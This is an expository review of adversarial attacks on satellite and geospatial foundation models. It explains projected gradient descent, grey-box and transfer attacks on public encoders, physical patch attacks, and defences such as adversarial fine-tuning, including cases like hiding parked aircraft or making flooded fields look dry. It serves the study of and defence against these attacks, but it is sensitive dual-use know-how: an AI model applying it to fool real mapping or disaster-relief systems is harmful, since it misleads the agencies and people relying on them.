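# Adversarial robustness of remote-sensing and geospatial foundation models

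## Geospatial foundation models and adversarial perturbations

A geospatial foundation model is a large neural network trained on a vast set of satellite or aerial images. Other people then adapt it to tasks such as mapping floods, telling crops apart or finding buildings. Developers build these models because overhead images are plentiful but labels for them are scarce. Satellites regularly photograph most of the planet, but someone has to visit a field to know for certain which crop grew there. A network that has already learned the general structure of overhead images needs fewer labelled examples for each new task, as Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues explain in *Prithvi-EO-2.0* (2024).

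An attacker can often make a neural network give a wrong answer about an image by slightly changing the pixel values in a pattern computed for the purpose. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, leaves the image looking the same to a person. Researchers have studied these perturbations for more than a decade on everyday photographs, but less on overhead images and very little on geospatial foundation models. This gap matters because farmers, relief agencies and armed forces use the same technology. Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) note in *Mission Critical* that models for assessing damage after natural disasters also have military applications.

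### How overhead images differ from photographs

Rolf and colleagues argue that satellite data are a separate kind of data for machine learning, and that methods made for photographs fit them badly. For example, a car park viewed from above has no right way up, whereas a photograph of a car has the wheels at the bottom. A satellite also keeps a roughly fixed height, so an object of known size covers a predictable number of pixels.

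The number of pixels an object spans depends on the ground sample distance, the width on the ground covered by one image pixel. The commercial satellite WorldView-3 has a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, but each image covers a small area that the satellite visits infrequently. The MODIS instrument covers large areas every day at 500 m. A car 4.5 m long spans 15 pixels in a WorldView-3 image and less than half the width of a pixel in the 10 m bands of the European satellite Sentinel-2. A MODIS pixel covers 25 hectares, so cars are not visible in MODIS images and an attack cannot hide one from a model that uses them.

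Many satellites record more than red, green and blue. Sentinel-2 records 13 bands, from visible light to shortwave infrared, and stores each value with 12 bits (4,096 levels), compared with 8 bits (256 levels) in an ordinary photograph. Sentinel-1 uses synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from reflected microwaves, and delivers two channels. The values from the two satellites represent different physical quantities. Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari (2026), in *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models*, stress that a model that does well on one sensor may fail on another when the wavelengths, resolution or atmospheric correction change.

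Satellites also pass over the same spot every few days, producing a series of images in which crops grow, floods recede and haze comes and goes. This regularity helps attackers because they often know the timing and viewing angle of the next image in advance, but the scene may have changed by then, which makes an attack harder to plan.

### How developers build and adapt the models

Prithvi and Clay are two openly released models built with the usual method. IBM, NASA and partner institutions built Prithvi. Its second version comes in two sizes, with 300 million and 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Szwarcman and colleagues pretrained this version on 4.2 million samples from a NASA archive that merges Landsat and Sentinel-2 images at 30 m resolution. Each sample shows one place on four dates, one to six months apart, in six bands: blue, green, red, near infrared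 and two in the shortwave infrared.

Pretraining uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of images without human labels. The software cuts the images into small square patches and hides some at random. In the 600-million-parameter model, a patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, so a training sample of four dates at 224 by 224 pixels yields 1,024 patches. The encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers called embeddings. The decoder takes these embeddings, together with placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the missing pixel values. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and true values.

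Clay works in much the same way but accepts many sensors. Its encoder takes each band's wavelength and the ground sample distance as inputs alongside the pixels. According to Clay Foundation's *Pretrained Model release v1.0* (2024), the developers trained that version on 70 million image chips. Reconstruction made up 95% of the loss, and the other 5% pulled Clay's embeddings towards those of DINO, a general-purpose encoder. According to Clay Foundation's *Quick Start Guide*, version 1.5 accepts data from sensors ranging from 0.5 m aerial photographs to 500 m MODIS, including radar, and produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers per image.

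The main alternative to masking is contrastive learning, which works by matching pairs. Two images that belong together, such as the same place in summer and winter or an optical and a radar image of one area, should receive similar embeddings, and unrelated images should receive different ones. Imtiaz and colleagues give the usual loss. For an image with embedding z, a partner with embedding z⁺ and a batch of images with embeddings zⱼ, it is

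−log [ exp(z · z⁺ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(z · zⱼ / τ) ],

where the dot product measures similarity and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The loss falls when the true partner scores higher than the rest of the batch. The method has a known hazard: if the pairs treat a real change, say a flood, as a nuisance to ignore, the encoder may stop registering floods.

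Masked training rewards accurate predictions of hidden patches, and contrastive training rewards outputs that stay stable under the differences between paired images, such as season or sensor. Neither loss penalises an encoder whose output changes sharply under small pixel changes that never occur in nature. Pretraining might still provide some adversarial robustness as a by-product, but only experiments could show this.

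After pretraining, a user attaches a head, a small network that turns embeddings into answers for one task. The option that takes the least computing power is to leave the encoder frozen, with its weights as released. Clay Foundation's *Classification head fine tuning* does this, training only a two-layer head to sort Sentinel-2 images into ten kinds of land use. For maps, the head has to label each pixel, so Clay Foundation's *Segmentation head fine tuning* uses feature maps from several intermediate layers of the frozen encoder. A user with more computing power can fine-tune, which means continuing to train the encoder together with the head. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Clay-CNN Hybrids* (2026) describes a landslide detector that uses Clay both frozen and with LoRA.

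Fine-tuning a shared model is much cheaper than pretraining a new one. Pretraining the larger Prithvi model took 240 GPUs and about 58,000 GPU-hours, whereas every fine-tuning experiment in the same paper ran on a single GPU. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2025) describes a separation of duties between a few large providers and many expert users. As a result, many systems contain the same encoder or a close relative of it.

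Vision-language models are a separate family that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. *GeoChat* (2023) presents one that can converse with a user about a scene in high-resolution overhead images. Prithvi and Clay cannot do this because they output embeddings, which a head turns into a class or a map. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* associates masked autoencoding with the fine-tunable vision models and contrastive learning with the vision-language ones. This is roughly right, but developers have also used contrastive learning to train encoders that never handle text, including MoCo and DeCUR, two of the models that Szwarcman and colleagues compared with Prithvi.

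Some satellite-pretrained models learn partly from general-purpose encoders. Clay learned a little from DINO, and DOFA learned partly from encoders pretrained on the everyday photographs of ImageNet. Some users skip satellite pretraining and adapt a general-purpose encoder directly. In *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition*, Chuc (2025) added task heads for overhead images to the image encoder from SAM 2, Meta's model for outlining objects in ordinary photographs and videos. Using only three visible bands, the resulting model beat the 300-million-parameter Prithvi on seven of eleven datasets. An attack that works on general-purpose encoders may therefore work on overhead-image systems built from them, whether or not it transfers to satellite-pretrained models.

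### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training lowers a loss by changing the model's weights. The standard attack holds the weights still and raises the loss by changing the image. Write x for the image as a list of pixel values, y for the correct answer, θ for the weights and L for the loss, which is large when the model is wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as finding the perturbation δ that solves

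maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. It is a proxy for the requirement that a person should not notice the change.

Two studies of satellite images that report the same perturbation budget, ε, may have permitted quite different changes to the measured light. When pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 permits a shift of 8 brightness levels in an 8-bit photograph and about 128 levels in a 12-bit Sentinel-2 band. Models also rescale each band before use. In Clay Foundation's template for adding a new sensor, the blue band has a standard deviation of 400 raw units and the near-infrared band one of 650, so an ε of 0.1 after rescaling would allow changes of 40 units in the blue band and 65 in the near-infrared band.

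The usual way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Against a correct label the attack climbs the loss; the word "descent" survives because climbing L is the same as descending −L.) The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. PGD repeats one update:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of L at x) ).

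Here α is the step size, sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry, and the projection Π clips every value to within ε of the original. In practice, Π also keeps every value within the image's valid range.

For example, suppose a model takes three pixels, computes a score s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.6, and converts it to a probability of "vehicle" by the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The image is (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) and contains a vehicle. The score is 2.4 − 1.2 + 1.0 − 1.6 = 0.6 and the probability is 0.65, so the model classifies the image correctly. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, 0.44. The attacker sets ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04.

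The gradient of this loss is −(1 − 0.65) times the weights (4, −3, 2), or about (−1.4, +1.1, −0.7), and its signs are (−, +, −). The first step therefore darkens pixels 1 and 3 by 0.04 and brightens pixel 2 by 0.04. The second step does the same, and the answer changes to "no vehicle". The third step would bring each pixel's total change to 0.12, which exceeds the budget, so the projection reduces it to 0.10.

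| Step | Pixel values | Score | Probability of "vehicle" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.56, 0.44, 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.42 | −0.12 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 3, before projection | 0.48, 0.52, 0.38 | −0.48 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 3, after projection | 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

A fourth step would hit the same limit and end at the same point. For a model this simple, the attacker could have reached that point in one step of size ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and it is exact for models of this form. In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change as the image changes, so taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one usually finds a more damaging perturbation.

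The three-pixel case also shows why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. If each pixel randomly rose or fell by 0.10, only one of the eight possible patterns would flip the answer. The difference between noise and an attack grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of magnitude m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by ε × m × n. A Prithvi training sample holds about 1.2 million values. If a linear score gave each value a weight of magnitude 0.001, changing every value by 1/255, with the signs chosen to push the score in one direction, would move it by 4.7. Random signs would typically move it by about 0.004. Real encoders are not linear, so this calculation explains how an invisible change could matter but does not prove that it does for Prithvi. Still, a model that tolerates haze, blur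 or sensor noise (usually called corruptions) may not tolerate an attack.

If a model keeps 60% of its accuracy under PGD, that figure is an upper limit on its robustness, because a stronger attack could lower it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that many defences have passed weak tests and later fallen to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. However, they tested only handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and the pattern may not hold for multi-date images with six bands.

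### What the attacker knows and wants

PGD uses gradients, which an attacker needs the model to compute. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, though in practice the architecture and weights are enough to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, except perhaps its answers to queries. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

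Grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows only part of the model, are unusually realistic for geospatial foundation models. IBM and its partners publish Prithvi under a permissive licence, as Sedona, Blumenstiel and Adriko show in *Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026), and anyone can download Clay's weights too. If an agency adds a private head to a frozen public encoder, only the head, a small part of the model, is secret. An attacker can use an exact copy of the encoder to design perturbations that target its embeddings. If the agency fine-tuned the encoder, the public copy is similar but not identical to the one in use, and how well an attack transfers has to be tested.

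An attacker who cannot inspect the model can query it many times and estimate the gradient from its confidence scores, or from its labels if it returns nothing else. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the perturbation on a different model they can inspect, called a surrogate, and applies it unchanged to the target model. This requires no interaction with the target before the attack. According to earlier work summarised by NIST, the success of a transfer attack depends mainly on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

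Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, as in the three-pixel example. A targeted attack must produce one chosen answer, such as "farm" for an airfield. To run PGD with a target, the attacker replaces the true label with the chosen one and takes steps that lower the loss. Targeted attacks are harder because the perturbation must move the model's output to one particular class rather than to any incorrect one.

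The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that give the result the attacker wanted, but studies calculate it in different ways. For example, suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly before an untargeted attack and 200 afterwards, and the attack corrects none of the original mistakes. The success rate is 75% (600 out of 800) if only the images the model first got right are counted. It is 80% if every wrong answer after the attack is counted, including the 200 the model got wrong before it. In a targeted attack, if the attacker wants the label "farm" and gets it for 120 of the 1,000 images, the success rate is 12%. For maps, where each image yields thousands of labels, researchers often report the drop in overlap between predicted and true regions instead. All these figures are hard to interpret without the perturbation budget, the attacker's level of access and the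 model's accuracy before the attack.

### Changing the file or changing the ground

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can edit the finished digital image. To do this, the attacker must reach the file between the satellite's receiver and the model, whether in an archive, in a processing service or on the network that joins them. The attacker can then change every value in every band by amounts too small to notice.

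A physical attack changes the scene before the satellite images it. Czaja, Fendley and colleagues (2018) describe the constraints on such attacks in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*, to their knowledge the first study of adversarial examples for visible-light satellite images. A scene can be 11 km wide, so an attacker cannot make subtle changes to all of it and must use a few patches of modest size instead. Within a patch, the materials limit how large the change can be, rather than the budget ε. Haze, sun angle and season alter the patch's appearance from one pass to the next. If the model uses infrared bands, the patch also needs the right reflectance in those bands, and available materials restrict which combinations of visible and infrared reflectance are possible.

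Czaja and colleagues digitally pasted opaque patches into satellite images, using each image's recorded ground sample distance to scale the patch so that its physical size stayed constant. They searched for a single patch that lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen label, summed over many images of the same place, because a patch on a roof has to work on every satellite pass. They built nothing on the ground, but their experiment respects more physical limits than PGD on a single image file does.

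Ground sample distance converts a patch's size in pixels to its size on the ground. A patch 20 pixels wide is 6 m across at the 0.3 m resolution of WorldView-3, about the size of a large tarpaulin. It is 200 m across at the 10 m resolution of Sentinel-2, and 600 m across at the 30 m resolution of Prithvi's pretraining images, where making it would require a construction project.

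## Why an attack on a shared encoder could affect many tasks

If a system has encoder f and head g, its answer to an image x is g(f(x)). The head receives only the embedding f(x), so an attacker with only the encoder's weights can spoil the answer by changing the embedding enough, without knowing what g is or which task it performs.

Users of satellite data often share images as well as an encoder. A single Sentinel-2 scene may be used to map crops, floods and buildings, so one altered file could cause errors in all three maps if they use the same encoder.

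The argument fails if small pixel changes barely move the embedding, or if they move it in directions that don't affect the head's output. It also fails if a user has retrained the encoder so heavily that the public copy no longer resembles it.

### Attacking the embedding instead of the task

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, put the argument into practice on general-purpose encoders. Their attack looks for the perturbation δ that solves

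minimise cos( f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The vector μ is the average embedding of a set of ordinary images. Subtracting it matters when all of an encoder's embeddings share a large common part. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. In the experiments, subtracting μ strengthened the attack only slightly, lowering accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for a masked autoencoder and by less than one percentage point for three other encoders.

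Pulfer and colleagues ran 50 steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, aiming for a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255. They tested 18 encoders, all trained on everyday photographs, with 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Some were masked autoencoders, the same family as Prithvi. The table shows some of the results.

| Encoder | Task | Score before attack | Score after attack |
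|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Classification (accuracy, %) | 96.3 | 0.1 |
| DINOv2, small | Segmentation (overlap with true regions, %) | 81.4 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2, small | Finding images of the same building, easy set (average precision, %) | 82.1 | 0.6 |
| DINOv2, largest | The same | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| CLIP | Classification from class names alone (accuracy, %) | 56.0 | 0.03 |
| SigLIP, inside the vision-language model PaliGemma | Open questions about an image (accuracy, %) | 76.9 | 41.6 |

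The small DINOv2 classifier kept 95.8% accuracy after heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring, so its tolerance of these corruptions did not predict its 0.1% accuracy under adversarial attack.

An attack on a known head is still slightly stronger at that head's task. An attack computed for the segmentation head cut the overlap score to 9.2% but left classification at 40.6%. An attack computed for the classification head reduced classification to zero and also cut segmentation to 19.8%. An attack that ignores the task therefore does broader damage, though the gain over a classification attack is modest.

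Other researchers have reported the same pattern. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack on CLIP and similar encoders that distorts both the embedding and the network's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. The attack worsened performance on captioning, classification, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) extends the idea to open video models and covers 24 tasks.

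Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping the image weakens the attack. This makes it harder to use on satellite systems, because providers of overhead images commonly resample them onto a map grid and cut them into tiles before a model processes them. An attacker who edits the file before these steps has to account for them.

The attack also has to target the layer that the head uses. When Pulfer and colleagues targeted the sixth of DINOv2's twelve layers, a classifier using the last layer kept 91.1% accuracy, compared with 7.5% when they targeted the last layer. Clay's example segmentation head uses several intermediate layers, so an attacker would probably have to distort those too.

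### How much fine-tuning protects

The figures above are for frozen encoders. Pulfer and colleagues also fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet and attacked them with perturbations computed on the original public versions. For DINOv2, accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the encoder frozen, 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. For a masked autoencoder, the corresponding figures were 6.2%, 15.6% and 87.3%. LoRA gave almost no protection, while full fine-tuning removed most of the danger from an attacker who had only the public copy.

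Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, reached a different conclusion. They trained 352 models from 21 public encoders and made about 20,000 comparisons between attacking and attacked models. One of their attacks used only the public encoder and reduced the cosine similarity between the attacked image's embedding and the original's, without subtracting an average. They report that it worked well whether or not the attacked model had been fully fine-tuned, and that it beat a query-based attack. The latter comparison favors their method, because the query-based attack had only 10 queries per image, far fewer than such attacks usually need. Their success rate also counts images that the model got wrong before the attack.

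The amount of retraining may explain much of the disagreement. Arakelyan and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets of tiny pictures, pets and flowers, whereas ImageNet has more than a million images and can change an encoder's weights much more. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that its attack stayed effective after fine-tuning on a small dataset and attributing this to the encoder's weights hardly changing. Users of geospatial foundation models typically have few labels too, so their fine-tuned encoders may stay close to the public copy, and they would be unwise to rely on the 92.4% figure.

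### Whether more bands make a model weaker

Satellite models often read more bands than the three in a photograph, and every extra value is one more that the attacker can change. A linear model shows how much this could matter. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes for a class before converting it to a probability. If the logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, the best attack shifts it by

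ε × ( |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ| ).

In the three-pixel example, the absolute weights 4, 3 and 2 add up to 9, so a budget of 0.10 moved the score by 0.9.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values with 3 bands and 652,288 with the 13 bands of Sentinel-2. Suppose a linear model for each type of image has one weight per value, all the weights in a model have the same size, and their squares add up to 1. With n values, each weight has magnitude 1/√n, and the absolute weights add up to √n, which is 388 for 3 bands and 808 for 13. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε = 1/255 can then shift the logit by 1.5 in the 3-band model and 3.2 in the 13-band model, a ratio of √(13/3), or about 2.1.

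Holding the squared weights to a fixed total is realistic, at least at the start of training, because developers normally give a neuron smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, to keep its output in a usable range. Goodfellow and colleagues instead kept the average weight constant, which makes the shift grow in proportion to n. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) accounted for the smaller starting weights and proved that the damage from a small attack grows with √n in many standard networks before training. Their proof does not cover transformers, which Prithvi and Clay use.

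Multispectral models are not necessarily weaker, because a model may put little weight on the added bands or not use them at all. The detector in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) uses only 3 of the 13 Sentinel-2 bands, so it has no more input channels than a model for color photographs.

An attack succeeds only if the shift it causes exceeds the margin, the amount by which the correct answer leads. If the margin is 1.0, the attacker needs an ε of 1/388 with 3 bands, or 0.66 of a brightness level on the 8-bit scale, but only 0.32 of a level with 13 bands. However, near infrared separates vegetation from bare soil far better than visible light does, so the added bands could easily widen the margin. If the margin grows by a factor of 2.1, the attacker again needs 0.66 of a level, and if it grows by more, the multispectral model is harder to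 fool than the 3-band one.

Experiments on image size suggest how the margin behaves in practice. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged 32-pixel photographs to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, vulnerability rose with √n, although the larger images contained no new information. A linear model could have widened its margin at the same rate by spreading its weights over the copies, but ordinary training evidently did not produce that solution. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, reduced the effect and removed it when strong enough, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

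Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, worked in the other direction, shrinking large pictures to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, then measured the mean squared change needed to fool a network on 90% of images. The largest pictures have 39 times as many inputs as the smallest, so a linear model with a constant margin predicts that the required change falls 39-fold. For the most robust networks, it fell about 6-fold on food and more than 20-fold on the AI-generated scenes. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common image network, it fell about 8-fold on food and 130-fold on the scenes. Under the linear model, this means the ResNet-50's margin grew with image size on food and shrank on the scenes.

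Both studies varied the resolution but not the number of bands, so they don't show whether extra bands add more to the margin than extra pixels do. Extra bands may well add more, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat one another, while a shortwave-infrared band measures something that a blue band does not.

### Differences between encoders

If general-purpose encoders all had the same weaknesses, an attacker would not need to know which one a system used. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tested this on detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector had a small head on a frozen encoder, which was CLIP, DINOv2 or Swin (a transformer that processes an image in local windows). The attackers knew the encoder but not the head, so they trained a stand-in head on real and AI-generated images and ran PGD with ε = 8/255 against the encoder and stand-in head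 together.

When made and tested on the same encoder, the attack succeeded on every image for CLIP and 99% for Swin, counting only images that the detector had first judged correctly. Perturbations made on CLIP fooled the Swin detector about 56% of the time, and those made on Swin fooled the CLIP detector at a similar rate. Attacks made on CLIP or Swin succeeded against DINOv2 on only 8% to 10% of images. Attacks made on DINOv2 succeeded on 31% of images against CLIP and 28% against Swin.

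Musso and colleagues attribute DINOv2's resistance to its training method and design, but they did not test that explanation, and the resistance does not hold in general. Their own white-box attack succeeded on 62% of images, and Pulfer and colleagues reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Musso and colleagues limited their attack to 14 steps, compared with 50 for Pulfer and colleagues. A stronger attack might have succeeded on more than 62% of images.

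More sophisticated attacks also transfer better between encoders. Pulfer and colleagues generally found weak and erratic transfer, even within one family of encoders. They then built attacks on iBOT, another general-purpose encoder, allowing a typical change of about 6.4 brightness levels. Plain PGD on iBOT's embedding lowered a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy only from 90.5% to 85.5%. A method that randomly transforms parts of the image while computing the gradient, which makes the perturbation less specific to one model, lowered it to 39.2%. Using an encoder that the attacker does not have therefore gives some protection, but tests with only a basic attack overstate it.

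The forensics study also exposes a weakness in the original argument. Musso and colleagues tried the attack of Arakelyan and colleagues, which moves the embedding away from its starting point without using any information about the task. It succeeded on only 50% of images for CLIP, 51% for Swin and 28% for DINOv2. With two possible answers, chance alone would give about 50%. The attack disrupted the detectors' answers without steering them toward the wrong ones. With CLIP, a randomly chosen fake scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image 88% of the time before the attack and 54% of the time afterwards.

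Steering took little extra knowledge. With a stand-in head trained on 100 real and 100 fake images from the detector's own training set, the attack succeeded against CLIP 98.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 70% when the attackers used a different dataset and did not know how the detector's makers had varied their training images. By analogy, someone who wants flooded fields to pass as dry could label a few hundred images and train a stand-in head. Attacking the embedding alone suits an attacker who wants to make a system useless, but a rough guess at the task helps when the goal is a particular wrong answer.

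### Whether adapted models inherit robustness

If a weakness in a public encoder can spread to every system built on it, robustness might spread too, and a developer would need to harden the encoder only once. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea early on in *Adversarial Robustness*, using a ResNet-50 and 32-pixel photographs. They combined ordinary and adversarial training at each stage. The results below are for a pretraining task in which the network chooses the right patch to fill a gap, which was the closest of their tasks to masked autoencoding. The attack was 20-step PGD with ε of about 8/255.

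| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Adversarial, all weights | 84.7 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary, all weights | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | Adversarial, all weights | 85.6 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, pretrained part frozen | 78.9 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial, pretrained part frozen | 74.3 | 37.7 |
| Adversarial | Ordinary, all weights | 94.7 | 0.0 |
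| Adversarial | Adversarial, all weights | 86.0 | 51.1 |

Adversarial fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain. Adding adversarial pretraining to this raised the result by less than one percentage point here and slightly lowered it with the two other pretraining tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights removed any robustness the pretraining had provided. Freezing the adversarially pretrained part preserved a little robustness, 6.3% in this case and 18.2% for a network pretrained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated.

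Those experiments are old and used a small network on tiny pictures. Later researchers have tried again to harden an encoder once, and the main obstacle has been the loss of accuracy on clean images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 defence that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82.0% to 68.7%. A national mapping agency would be unlikely to accept that loss across all its images to guard against a rare attack.

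Lei and colleagues' design runs three encoders side by side. Two are public encoders that they fine-tuned adversarially, and the third is trained only on the user's clean images. The system weights the three outputs by confidence, since the third encoder should be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones. With encoders pretrained on one set of small photographs, average accuracy on clean images matched the baseline on two datasets and rose from 79.2% to 94.5% on traffic signs. The researchers also report large gains under attack across tasks after a single round of adversarial tuning.

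This result is more encouraging for inherited robustness than the 2020 results, but it covers a narrower threat. Lei and colleagues aimed to stop perturbations computed on public encoders. An attacker who knew about all three encoders could run PGD against the whole system. The defence also needs three encoders at run time, which adds considerable computation when mapping a continent.

Fine-tuning all the weights of a hardened public encoder in the ordinary way makes attacks computed on the public copy less likely to work, but it can also erase the encoder's robustness. If it does, an attacker who later obtains the fine-tuned weights will face a model with no defence. Adversarial fine-tuning avoids this, but it requires extra computation for each new task. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran a 10-step attack on every batch of training images.

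## What has been tested on satellite-pretrained encoders

Direct evidence on satellite-pretrained encoders is scarce. In December 2026, a few searches of the preprint server arXiv by model name found no gradient attack on Prithvi, Clay, DOFA, SatMAE (an early masked autoencoder for satellite images) or TerraMind (a model for several sensors from IBM and the European Space Agency). The searches did not cover journals, theses or code repositories, so such an attack may exist. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) audited 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found adversarial attacks in only one, the paper on the HyperSIGMA model.

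### Direct attacks

HyperSIGMA is a model for hyperspectral images, which record hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. *HyperSIGMA* (2024) tests it on labelling land cover in Indian Pines, a 1992 aerial image of Indiana farmland. The model was fine-tuned on 50 samples per class and tested on the rest, with ε set to 0.1 for both the fast gradient sign method and PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

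| Model | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSFCN | 82.6 | 60.3 | 1.5 |
| SACNet | 88.6 | 80.2 | 30.2 |
| RCCA | 94.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| S³ANet | 96.2 | 95.5 | 42.0 |
| HyperSIGMA | 96.8 | 96.6 | 95.9 |

HyperSIGMA appears to resist PGD far better than S³ANet, a network designed to withstand attacks. However, when the developers raised ε to 1.0 for the one-step attack, HyperSIGMA's accuracy still barely changed, while most of the other models declined rapidly by ε = 0.4. A perturbation that large should hurt any model that depends on its input, so the attack may have failed to find a harmful direction.

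Overconfidence could cause such a failure. The developers fine-tuned for 1,000 epochs on a small training set, which is enough for a large network to fit its examples almost perfectly. When a model gives the correct answer a probability of nearly 1, the gradient of the loss can become so small that it rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves any pixel with a zero gradient unchanged, however large ε is. An attacker can avoid this problem by raising the score of a wrong class relative to the right one, because the difference between the two scores does not flatten out as the loss does. Until someone tries this on HyperSIGMA, 95.9% is only a loose upper limit on its robustness.

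A different kind of attack did weaken a detector built on the same encoder. In *Anti-Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection*, Lin, Young and Benediktsson (2026) tried to hide objects such as parked aircraft from detectors that flag pixels whose spectra differ from their surroundings. Their method needs no access to the detector. It computes a haze-like perturbation that shrinks the spectral differences between the objects and the background, and adds false anomalies as decoys. Across five scenes, the perturbation lowered the HyperSIGMA detector's average AUC from 0.97 to 0.72. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous pixel above a random background pixel, so guessing gives 0.5.

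The drop may come from the detector's training labels rather than the encoder. Lin and colleagues had no true labels, so they trained the detector on provisional ones that a simple statistical method derived from the input image. They acknowledge that the perturbation may have corrupted those labels, in which case a more robust encoder would have helped little.

*From Clouds to Hallucinations* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing satellite-pretrained encoders with general-purpose ones. It describes an attack on the retrieval step in systems that answer questions about an image by first finding the texts whose embeddings are closest to the image's. Han and colleagues added synthetic cloud and haze to 700 overhead images and adjusted five settings, such as opacity and haze strength, until weather descriptions ranked higher in the results. They used trial and error instead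 of gradients, scoring each candidate with the encoder under attack. The table shows the percentage of images for which weather text reached the top five results.

| Encoder | Training images | No added cloud | Unadjusted cloud | Optimised cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP, ViT-B/32 | Everyday, then overhead | 0.7 | 16.4 | 43.3 |
| RemoteCLIP, ViT-B/32 | Everyday, then overhead | 0.9 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
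| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Everyday | 0.9 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | Everyday | 0.4 | 11.3 | 19.9 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Everyday | 0.9 | 22.1 | 39.3 |

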